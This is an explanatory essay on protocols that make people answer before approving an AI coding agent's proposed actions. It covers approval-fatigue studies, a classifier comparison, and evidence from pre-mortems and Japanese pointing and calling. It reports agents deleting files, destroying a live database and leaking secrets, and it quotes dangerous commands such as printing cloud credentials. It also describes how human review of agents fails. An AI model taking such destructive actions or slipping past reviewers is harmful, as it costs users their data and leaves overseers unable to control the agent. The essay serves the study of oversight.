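# Forced-response protocols for people who review the actions of AI agents

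## What happens when a reviewer only has to click "approve"?

A forced-response protocol requires a person to give a specific kind of answer before approving an action that an AI system proposes. For instance, they might have to say what could go wrong with the action or what the right action would have been. Usually, the system shows the action and the person only has to click "approve" or "reject". This is called passive approval, and it is the baseline that any forced-response protocol has to beat.

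An AI agent connects the kind of language model used in a chatbot to tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer), so that it can take actions as well as return text. The model writes a tool call, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. This loop can run for hundreds of rounds in a session, on the user's own machine and with the user's privileges, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

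Some of those actions can do damage, so many agents stop first and ask. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which a permission prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. The prompt names the action and offers a yes and a no. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a browser game built around such prompts, and two of its commands give an idea of the range:

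| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Command in the prompt | `npm test` | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` |
| What it does | Runs the project's own tests | Prints the secret keys to the user's Amazon cloud account |
| Choices | Approve or deny | Approve or deny |

Nothing in the layout separates them. The reviewer has to read the line and know what it means.

The reviewer is usually the user who gave the agent the task, most often a programmer in the middle of other work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, half of them every day. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. One practitioner whom Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to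 click something".

Two numbers describe how well such a reviewer does: the catch rate, which is the share of bad actions they reject, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of acceptable actions they reject. Both are needed because someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but also blocks every acceptable action. In Wauters's game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

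Two psychological effects, automation bias and habituation, lower the catch rate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An agent that proposes a command has in effect recommended it, so the reviewer is already inclined to approve. Habituation is the weakening of attention to a signal that keeps returning without consequence. After forty harmless prompts in a row, the reviewer looks less carefully at the forty-first. Automation bias can affect even the first prompt of the day, while habituation should get worse as the prompts pile up.

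### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on passive approval during coding work. The company published it in August to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with an automatic check for most users. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

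Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six it was the other way round. Those figures fix the remaining cells:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
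|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, the testers stopped 6, about 5%, which is worse than their overall record. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. These are small numbers, but they give little support to the hope that human reviewers will catch what an automatic check misses.

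Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a fall. But even early in a session, testers let about five in six dangerous commands through, so habituation that built up during the session cannot be the main reason for the 13.6%. Testers may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or something closer to automation bias may have affected them from the first prompt, but the study's design cannot separate these explanations.

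It is unclear how far these figures carry over to real work. The testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study, with none of their own code at risk, which may well have made them more careless than an owner would be. But they also knew they were under evaluation, which may have made them more careful. And a command swapped in from outside presumably had little to do with the task, so it should have been easier to notice than an agent's real mistake, which tends to look like part of the job.

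Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so comparing early prompts with late ones means comparing different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may already have been quick clickers. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned the position of the command. It also does not give a false-rejection rate for the testers, so we can't tell how many good commands they rejected to reach 13.6%. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since with this many people it moves the figure by only about two percentage points.

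The company that ran the test was also making a case for its own product. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behavior, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have passed the classifier. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the related claim that the automatic check stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

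Other experiments from 2026 give much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged requests, half of which were unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases, in which 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the task required.

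| Study | Bad requests | Catch rate | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Wauters, browser game | about 34% | about 66% | no overall rate |

The rows involve different people judging different actions, so we can't tell from the table what caused the differences in catch rate. Still, where the catch rate is high, bad requests were common and judging them was the whole task. Wauters warns that his players knew it was a test and that real threats are rare. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were there to code, and the bad command appeared only once.

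The game also provides the best sign that ignorance is not the main problem. Its players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything on the machine, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of commands that the company describes as clearly dangerous. Some of the players came from a programmers' news site and may know more than the average user, but people who are looking for such commands mostly recognize them.

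### Approval in everyday use

Figures from ordinary use of Claude Code fit the experiment. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. Neither number alone proves inattention. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. But the high approval rate does show that reviewers get little practice in saying no. Approval is nearly always the right answer, so reading a prompt before clicking almost never changes the outcome.

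Many users no longer answer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent in practice to allowing everything, since a rule that allows any Python command allows anything a Python program can do. Experience seems to make this more common. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%.

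People describe their own behavior more favorably. Of the 107 practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

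One of Anthropic's figures doesn't fit the pattern. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions.

The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that reflexive approval is not limited to careless people. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

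The gap between 39% and 3% could have several causes. Users who reject a plan are often asking for changes. The negative option in the plan dialog is "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change, as Anthropic's documentation explains. Some of the 39% must be ordinary revision requests unrelated to danger, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch dangerous plans. A plan also gives reviewers more to object to, because it exposes misunderstandings and poor approaches that one line of shell usually doesn't. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in mostly because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

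*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what existing agents show reviewers on their approval screens. It ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative and the raw command on a single line, which is the dominant form in practice, as the least. Plans also appear far less often than command prompts, so reviewers have less opportunity to become habituated to approving plans.

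Usage figures don't show how much each of these contributes. But turning down a plan usually takes more effort than approving it, because the user has to say what should change, and users still turn down about four plans in ten. This suggests that people are willing to write an answer when they can understand what they are reviewing and expect their answer to make a difference. It is far less certain that they would do the same for the hundredth shell command of the day.

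### Too many prompts, and too little in them

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them on the software platform GitHub. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a working attack, and 83 describe flaws with no demonstrated impact yet. Among the reports of harm or working attacks, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% involved deleting them, and 17% involved leaking secrets. Some agents wiped entire drives. Among the reports that make clear whether the user could recover, 40% describe damage that could not be fully repaired.

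The researchers assigned causes to the model, the program around it and the user, often to more than one. User review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the actions had been approved automatically. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), in which the agent never asks for approval, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, a few of which also count among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide.

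A reviewer may be asked to approve a command that is hard to understand. In response to a request to replace the word "hello" in a file, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed the user a chain of shell commands that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it does not, edits the file in place and searches the result. The user could also choose to approve and not be asked again about that type of edit. Short commands can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Approving `cargo build`, which compiles a program, carries a similar risk. If one of the program's third-party components is malicious, the build can read the user's private login key, even though the prompt shows only `cargo build`.

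The 105 reported cases don't measure how often human review fails, because people post about the drive that an agent erased, but hardly anyone posts about the prompt that led them to stop and say no. The cases do document two different failures. People stop reading prompts when there are too many, and reading a prompt doesn't help when it contains too little information.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the content matters. They gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different approval screen:

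- A conventional prompt with a short description led to approval of 55% of unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action added, the share was 43%.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, it was 33%.
- With the same facts arranged into one statement of what the action would bring about, it was 24%.

The difference between the last two screens could be chance. The overall drop is large, even though reviewers still only had to choose between approve and deny. However, the median decision time rose from 16 seconds on the conventional screen to 33 on the last one, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%. A forced-response protocol has to do better than this simpler remedy or be used alongside it.

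In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts did not, by themselves, lead people to review actions more closely. People who could set standing rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while others saw 18. When an action that overstepped the task did reach them, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action. The two rates are not fully comparable, because each person's rules determined which actions they were asked about.

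Anthropic's study had no group that had to answer before approving, so it can't show whether requiring testers to write down what could go wrong with the command would have changed its numbers. If most of the 910 who approved had never taken in the command on the screen, the requirement might have stopped many of them, since commands of this kind are recognizable to people who look. If they had read it and trusted the agent anyway, or could not work out what it did, they might have typed "nothing" and approved it. A tester fifty prompts into a session might have typed "nothing" without reading the command at all.

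## What does a forced-response protocol ask for, and why might it work?

A forced response can come before or after the reviewer sees the agent's proposed action. In risk naming, the reviewer reads the proposal and then writes what could go wrong with it. In prediction before reveal, the reviewer writes what the right action would be and only then sees the proposal. Both reviews still end with "approve" or "reject", so any gain over passive approval has to come from what the reviewer thinks about before deciding.

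### One database change, reviewed in two ways

Suppose an online shop keeps its customers' details in a database. Last week its programmers created 40 fake customer accounts to try out a new checkout page, and one of them now asks an agent to remove those accounts. The agent proposes to run this command on the live database, the one that serves real customers:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%';`

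The command deletes every customer whose email address contains the letters "test". It matches all 40 fake accounts, but it also matches a real customer whose address begins with "greatest.hits".

The example is invented, but agents do make serious mistakes with databases. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"; Antipov, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that mistook a developer's live database for the test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

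With risk naming, the review of the shop's command would go like this:

1. The approval screen shows the programmer's request, the proposed command and the database on which it will run.
2. The reviewer writes the most likely harm, for instance "the pattern may also match real customers".
3. The reviewer writes what would show whether that is so: "count the matching accounts first; there should be 40".
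4. Someone runs the count, which changes nothing in the database, and the reviewer approves or rejects. If the answer is 312, the reviewer has a reason to say no.

Without the count, the reviewer would have only a vague, easily dismissed worry about a command that is probably fine.

With prediction before reveal, the order changes:

1. The screen shows the request and the state of the system: which database the agent has connected to, what the customer table holds and what the agent has done so far. It hides the proposal.
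2. The reviewer writes the right next action, for instance "delete the 40 accounts on last week's list, by account number".
3. The software locks that answer and shows the proposal.
4. If the two differ, the reviewer must explain the mismatch before approving or rejecting. Here the agent picks out accounts by a piece of text and the reviewer by account number, and anyone who tries to explain the difference will probably wonder which other addresses contain that text.

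The reviewer can write the prediction as a plain sentence instead of database code. But the reviewer or another program then has to judge whether the sentence and the command mean the same thing. Two commands can look different but have the same effect, or look identical but run on different databases.

Checking a risk before acting doesn't always need a person. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a process in which one AI model drafts a database change and rehearses it on a copy, and a second model reviews the request and measurements from the rehearsal. The company, which sells database tools, found that models acting alone broke live databases 13 times in its tests. The two-model process blocked 12 of the 13 and approved 99.7% of the safe changes. A person who types answers has to add something to automated checks like these, just as Anthropic's testers would have had to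 add something to its classifier.

### Delays, second clicks and checklists

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for various design features that make a person think before accepting a suggestion. The simplest is a delay, such as an "approve" button that stays grey for ten seconds, but the reviewer can spend those seconds looking at another window. Another is a second click ("Are you sure?"), which repeats a question the reviewer has just answered. A reviewer can get past either one without reading the command, and neither produces evidence of whether they read it.

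A checklist is closer to risk naming, because it directs attention to particular hazards with questions such as whether this is the live database, whether there is a recent backup, and whether the change can be undone. The list's author has already thought of the hazards, though, so the reviewer only has to recognize whether each one applies.

A prepared list can remind people of considerations they would otherwise miss. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) describes an experiment by Bond, Carlson and Keeney in which business students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship. The students then saw a master list compiled from other people's answers and ticked the items they considered relevant. They ticked 15 on average, but had come up with only about half of these themselves. In a follow-up study, about half of the participants said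 they had missed objectives because they concentrated on one category, which crowded out the others.

A reviewer who has to name one risk could easily do the same. Once they have thought that an action might affect the wrong rows, they may never consider that it might run on the wrong database. A checklist would remind them to check the database, but no general checklist will mention an address that happens to contain "test". It therefore seems sensible to list the few known hazards and use the open question for risks specific to the action.

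### How naming a risk changes what the reviewer looks for

The usual argument for risk naming starts from anchoring, the pull that a suggested answer has on a person's own judgment. Soll and colleagues explain that an anchor leads people to search their memory and other sources for information that agrees with it, and to overlook information that favors other answers. People also read ambiguous information in favor of the option they are already leaning toward. A proposed command could well have the same effects. Someone who reads the shop's command with the fake accounts in mind will think of the addresses it is supposed to match. Asking them to name a harm prompts them to look for other addresses it might match.

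Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this kind of instruction in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told explicitly to consider the opposite possibility, and others got materials that made it more noticeable. In both experiments, these methods corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Writing "please check carefully" in a permission prompt resembles the weaker instruction, since reviewers are told to be careful but not what to look for.

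Those experiments measured bias in social judgments, a fairly different task from spotting a bad command. In a somewhat closer test, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts in a real-world setting a suggested value and asked them to list arguments against it. The suggestion then had less effect on the experts' own estimates. Their situation resembles that of a reviewer faced with someone else's proposal, except that the reviewer can't adjust an approval by degrees, as the experts could their estimates.

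The reason this works affects how the question should be worded. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) starts from the well-established effect that people who explain how a hypothetical event might happen then judge it more likely. In an early demonstration, Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain why the patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely after explaining it.

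Explaining an opposite outcome as well reduces this bias. Hirt and Markman ran three experiments to find out why, and concluded that the alternative doesn't have to be the opposite. Explaining any other outcome led people to consider still more alternatives on their own, which made their judgments less biased, but only if the outcome they explained seemed plausible to them.

Naming a risk may help even if reviewers don't name the actual harm, because naming another believable one could lead them to search more widely and find it. But a token answer such as "data loss" should do very little if the reviewer doesn't believe it. Explaining an event also makes it seem more likely, so a reviewer who describes a harm in detail may come to expect it and reject a good action. When nearly all actions are good, even a small bias toward rejection would cause many false rejections.

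### Imagining that the action has already failed

A stronger form of risk naming would have the reviewer imagine that the command ran an hour ago and turned out to be a disaster, and then explain why. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight. Soll and colleagues write that people who think about a failure as if it had already happened tend to find possible causes that they miss when they look ahead, but add that "more research is needed".

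Their evidence is a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which people often misreport. Collins explains in *The premortem* that imagining an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons than considering that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. The psychologist Gary Klein, writing for managers in 2007, reported this as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes. The distinction matters to a reviewer because 30% more guesses don't help if they don't include the pattern that matches real customers.

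Klein's article presented the pre-mortem, an exercise for project teams. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of, and the team then uses those reasons to strengthen the plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the exercise in 2010 (abstract in the proceedings of ISCRAM's *7th International Conference on Information Systems for Crisis Response and Management*). In their study, 178 people evaluated a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under one of five conditions: a baseline, a general critique, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, or a pre-mortem. Both kinds of list lowered confidence in the plan more than the baseline did, and the pre-mortem lowered it most. Collins says the pre-mortem's effect was about twice that of the lists. The researchers do not report the same reliable drop for the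 general critique.

They measured confidence, and it is unclear how closely that relates to catching errors. An exercise that made people equally doubtful of every plan would raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, and a reviewer could get the same result by rejecting plans at random. To show a real gain, an experiment needs to include both good and bad plans and find that doubt grows more for the bad ones.

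In a later study, *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to evaluate a response to a security breach. Imagining failure lowered the students' confidence, while imagining success made no reliable difference compared with a control task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, people working alone lost about as much confidence as people in groups. This is useful to know because whoever approves an agent's commands usually does so alone.

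*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a more worrying result from four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem again reduced confidence, but the reasons people gave for their imagined failures tended to be outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were also no more likely than others to act to improve their results. Reviewers may not make the same excuses, since the plan is the agent's and they have less need to protect their pride, but they might still fail to act. A reviewer could write "the database could fail" under every command and approve it anyway, which is another reason to ask what would show the harm as well as what the harm is.

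A 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins describes in detail, comes nearest to counting caught errors. The researchers divided 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unforeseen problems had come up. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and were better at finding the problems that had occurred in the real project.

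This is good evidence that imagining failure can turn up real problems, but it comes from teams of experts who spent 45 minutes on one plan. A reviewer of shell commands may spend 45 seconds on one command and see another soon after. The technique therefore seems better suited to the plans that agents present for approval than to single commands.

### Why a prediction makes the check independent

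Risk naming is meant to correct the influence of a proposal the reviewer has already seen, while prediction before reveal is meant to prevent that influence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists anchoring among the biases that get in the way of overseeing agents. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer who has to commit to an answer first is making an independent check, meaning one made without knowing the answer being checked. Nurses do the same for some medicines, when a second nurse checks a dose without seeing the first nurse's result.

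Railway workers often don't check independently. In a Japanese rolling-stock works, one worker tightens the bolts and two others may then check them, but the bolts already carry chalk marks from the earlier work. *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error* (Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such marks matter. The researchers, from Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, recruited 209 university students and analyzed the results of 183.

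Each student searched 12 screens of 160 Japanese characters for four target characters and clicked on the ones they found. Six of the screens each contained 12 targets, 48 lookalikes and 100 other characters, and the other six contained no targets. Some students went through the screens only once. For the rest, either the same student or another one did a second check. In half of these second checks, the characters marked in the first check stayed red, and in the other half the software turned them back to black. A target counted as missed only if it was missed in both checks, and a wrong mark counted only if it was made in both.

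Students missed fewer targets with every kind of double check than with a single check. Those who did both checks themselves missed fewer when their first set of marks was hidden, and did about as well as two students checking separately. Those who could see their earlier marks spent less time on the second check than the control group spent on a single check, presumably because they trusted what they had already done.

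Wrong marks averaged 0.12 for one student and 0.36 for two students when the first result was visible, and fell to zero when it was hidden. The scoring rule explains at least part of this drop, because when the first result was hidden, a wrong mark counted only if both checks independently picked the same wrong character, which should almost never happen.

The comparison with agents has a weakness, because an agent and its reviewer are two parties and so resemble the pairs of students more than the student who checked alone. Masuda and colleagues report a clear benefit from hiding the first result when people checked their own work, but no significant reduction in missed targets for the pairs. The benefit might still extend to agents if a reviewer who has approved forty of an agent's commands trusts it about as much as they trust themselves. The researchers suggest that strong trust in a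 partner may lead to careless checking, but they have not tested this, and their pairs were strangers.

They also don't know why hiding the marks helped. People may try less hard when they can see that someone has already checked, or the red characters may draw the eye away from the black ones. They warn that hiding the marks adds work. Someone has to wipe off the chalk or print a second form, the check takes longer, and someone then has to compare the two sets of results and may make a mistake.

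In the experiment, software made the comparison, and every character was either a target or not. A reviewer has to compare a prediction with a proposal when several actions might be right.

### What a mismatch is worth

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much depends on that comparison. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The reviewer's prediction differs from the proposal for 70% of the harmful actions. It also differs for 20% of the good ones, because there is often more than one acceptable way to do something.

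| | Harmful actions | Good actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs | 7 | 198 | 205 |
| Prediction matches | 3 | 792 | 795 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 7 of the 205 mismatches, about 3%, involve a harmful action, compared with 1% of all actions. Mismatches therefore let the reviewer concentrate on a fifth of the actions, but there are still 28 harmless mismatches for every harmful one. If the reviewer rejects 80% of the harmful actions that produce a mismatch, they stop 5.6 of the 10 harmful actions. If they also reject a tenth of the good actions that differ from their prediction, they block about 20 good actions.

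A catch rate of 56% would be a great improvement on the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. But it depends most on the assumption that reviewers reject 80% of harmful mismatches, which I don't much trust. By the time a harmful mismatch appears, the reviewer has explained away dozens of harmless ones, and habituation sets in under just these conditions. If reviewers rejected only 13.6% of harmful mismatches, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the protocol would stop about one harmful action in ten, which is no better than clicking.

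This is worse because harmful actions are rare. In the example, a mismatch multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 3.5 (70% divided by 20%). That factor stays the same however rare harmful actions are, so if only one action in 10,000 is harmful, only about one mismatch in 2,900 involves a harmful action.

Reducing the number of harmless mismatches would help more. Reviewers could predict a few properties of the right action instead of its exact form. For the shop's command, they might predict which database the change belongs on and how many accounts it should delete. Many acceptable commands would share those two properties. If predictions differed for 5% of the good actions instead of 20%, and the rate for harmful actions stayed the same, about one mismatch in eight would involve a harmful action. However, a harmful action could go unnoticed if its fault lies in a property that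 reviewers weren't asked to predict.

Even a reviewer who handled every mismatch perfectly could not catch more than 7 of the 10 harmful actions this way, because the reviewer would have proposed the other three too. Some of these will be mistakes that anyone might make. If the agent mistakes the live database for the test one because of a misleading name in the settings, a reviewer who looks at the same settings may well predict the same command, and the match will then reassure them. Independence in the railway sense means only that the reviewer hasn't seen the agent's answer, so the two can still make the same mistake.

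A mismatch also leaves the reviewer to choose between two actions, and people aren't especially good at such choices. Soll and colleagues note that averaging two estimates of a quantity tends to work better than trying to pick the better one, partly because people are poor at telling which one that is. Two database commands can't be averaged, so the reviewer has to pick one. Asking for an explanation could also backfire. A reviewer who explains why the agent might have chosen a different command is explaining how the agent could be right. Going by Hirt and Markman's work, that should make the agent seem more likely to be right. It would probably be safer to ask for one reason why the agent's action might be better and one reason why the reviewer's own might be.

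All of this assumes that the reviewer can predict good actions reasonably well. If the agent knows the database much better than the reviewer, the reviewer will often predict a poor action when the agent proposes a good one. Suppose that predictions differ for 60% of the good actions. There are then 7 harmful mismatches and 594 harmless ones, so a mismatch raises the chance of harm only from 1% to about 1.2%. As agents improve, more reviewers will be in this position. Risk naming requires less knowledge, since a person who could never have written the shop's command can still notice that it should delete 40 accounts and is about to delete 312.

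## What does pointing and calling on Japanese railways show?

Railway workers in Japan have used a kind of forced response for about a century. Before they act on a signal, gauge or switch, they point at it and say its state aloud. This practice is called *shisa kanko*, or "pointing and calling". Unlike in risk naming or prediction before reveal, the worker only has to say what is there. Someone reviewing the online shop's command this way might point at the approval screen and say "live database, customer table, 312 accounts" before deciding.

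In an example from The Japan Times, a worker checking that a valve is open looks at it, calls "Valve open!", draws back the right hand, points at the valve and calls "OK!". Train drivers do much the same with signals. According to Sato (2023), in *Research on the Prevention of Prospective Memory Errors in Train Drivers*, a driver who calls "second block, proceed" is confirming that a particular signal allows the train to continue.

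The origin of the practice is uncertain. One story credits Yasoichi Hori, who drove steam trains in the early 1900s and feared that his failing sight would make him miss a signal. He called out each signal to his fireman, who confirmed it by calling back, and the method was in a railway manual by 1913. According to *Pointing and Calling*, by the former conductor Nishiue, the pointing dates from the late 1920s, and the national railway began requiring staff to point when calling signals in 1970. A worker who points and calls alone has no second person to disagree with a call, as Hori's fireman could.

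The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association has taught pointing and calling since the 1980s, and it is now common in factories, on building sites and among healthcare workers who prepare medicines.

### The experiment behind the 85% figure

Nearly all popular accounts report that people made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they took no special precaution and 0.38 when they pointed and called, a reduction of almost 85%. These figures come from a laboratory experiment that researchers at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute ran in 1994, although 99% Invisible's *Through the Motions* describes the result as a reduction in "workplace errors". Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996) published the experiment as *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*.

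Haga (2017), in *How can psychology contribute to safety?*, describes the method. Colored circles appeared on a screen in random order, and participants pressed the button of the matching color as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

- point at the circle and call its color, then press
- point only, then press
- call only, then press
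- press without doing either

People who pointed and called made significantly fewer errors than people in any other condition. Pointing alone also reduced errors. Calling alone seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Japan Times and Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right* both report that it was significant. Reaction times did not differ significantly between the conditions.

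Other experiments give the result some support. *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) summarizes a 1965 experiment in which Kiyomiya and colleagues had people respond to one of five visual signals under the same four conditions. Pointing and calling significantly reduced errors there too, and again in the second experiment in the 1996 paper, which used misleading signals that tended to trigger the wrong response. In student experiments at Osaka University, reported in a bachelor's thesis on time pressure and pointing and calling (2017), Kajita found that the benefit persisted when people had to hurry.

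This evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Everyone in the 1994 experiment knew that a blue circle called for the blue button, and even those who took no precaution were right 97.6% of the time. Their errors were slips, in which a person means to do the right thing and does something else. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. The experiment gives us no reason to expect that pointing and calling would reduce that rate by the same proportion, to about 14%, because a tester who approves a dangerous command has usually meant to press "approve".

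### What pointing and calling each contribute

Researchers have proposed several reasons why pointing and calling works. *Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments that tested five of them. Participants did each task with and without pointing or calling, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition. An earlier account of such tests appears in the August 2010 issue of *Unyu Anzen* ("Transport Safety"), the Japanese transport ministry's newsletter.

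| Supposed effect | Task | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing directs attention | Count dots scattered over a sheet of paper | 29 | More accurate with pointing |
| Calling helps memory | Watch a series of colored signals, then judge whether the last matched an earlier one | 48 | Better for the signal one back, worse for the signal three back |
| Calling exposes errors | Press for black circles but not for an occasional white one | 118 | Fewer wrong presses with calling |
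| Pointing and calling keep people alert | Watch for a rare signal for an hour | About 20 | Fewer errors with a bent arm and moderate voice, more with a straight arm and loud voice |
| Pointing prevents hasty responses | Pick the larger of two numbers, sometimes by value and sometimes by printed size | 25 | Fewer errors with pointing |

In the number task, the researchers also had people attend to the task for one second before responding, without pointing. Error rates were about the same as with pointing, so for this kind of error the gesture may only make people wait. People in the experiment spent that second on the task, though, unlike someone waiting for a greyed-out "approve" button.

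The memory result is more a reason for caution. Saying the current color aloud helped people remember the previous one but made them worse at remembering the color three back. The newsletter suggests that people do better at their own pace when a task is complex and unfamiliar. A reviewer reading a command has to remember the original request and perhaps several earlier steps. Having to answer aloud or in writing about the command could make the reviewer forget some of them.

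Takahashi and Haga (2003), in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* ("The effect of pointing and calling on memory performance"), tested memory in a task more like industrial work. Sixteen students saw an instruction for four seconds, for instance to set motor 1A to 1954 revolutions per minute. After a distracting task of 1 or 30 seconds, they had to find the right device among 16 that differed only in model number, and then type in the setting. Each student did this many times, with and without pointing at the instruction and reading it aloud.

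Pointing and calling reduced errors overall, but only because the students recalled the setting better. They were no better at picking the right device, and some participants' comments suggested that the procedure had got in the way of remembering. For the shop's database, better recall of the setting is less useful than better choice of device, because an agent that runs a correct command on the wrong database has in effect picked the wrong device.

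A study of drug names gives a slightly better result for lookalikes. Mitobe and Higuchi (2016), in *Does finger pointing toward drug names prevent confusion between similar names*, showed 16 people four drug names at a time and asked them to decide quickly whether a target drug was among them. Pointing reduced errors only when exactly one of the names resembled the target. The researchers think pointing helps mainly where errors are already fairly common. Pointing also made people look at each name more often and for longer.

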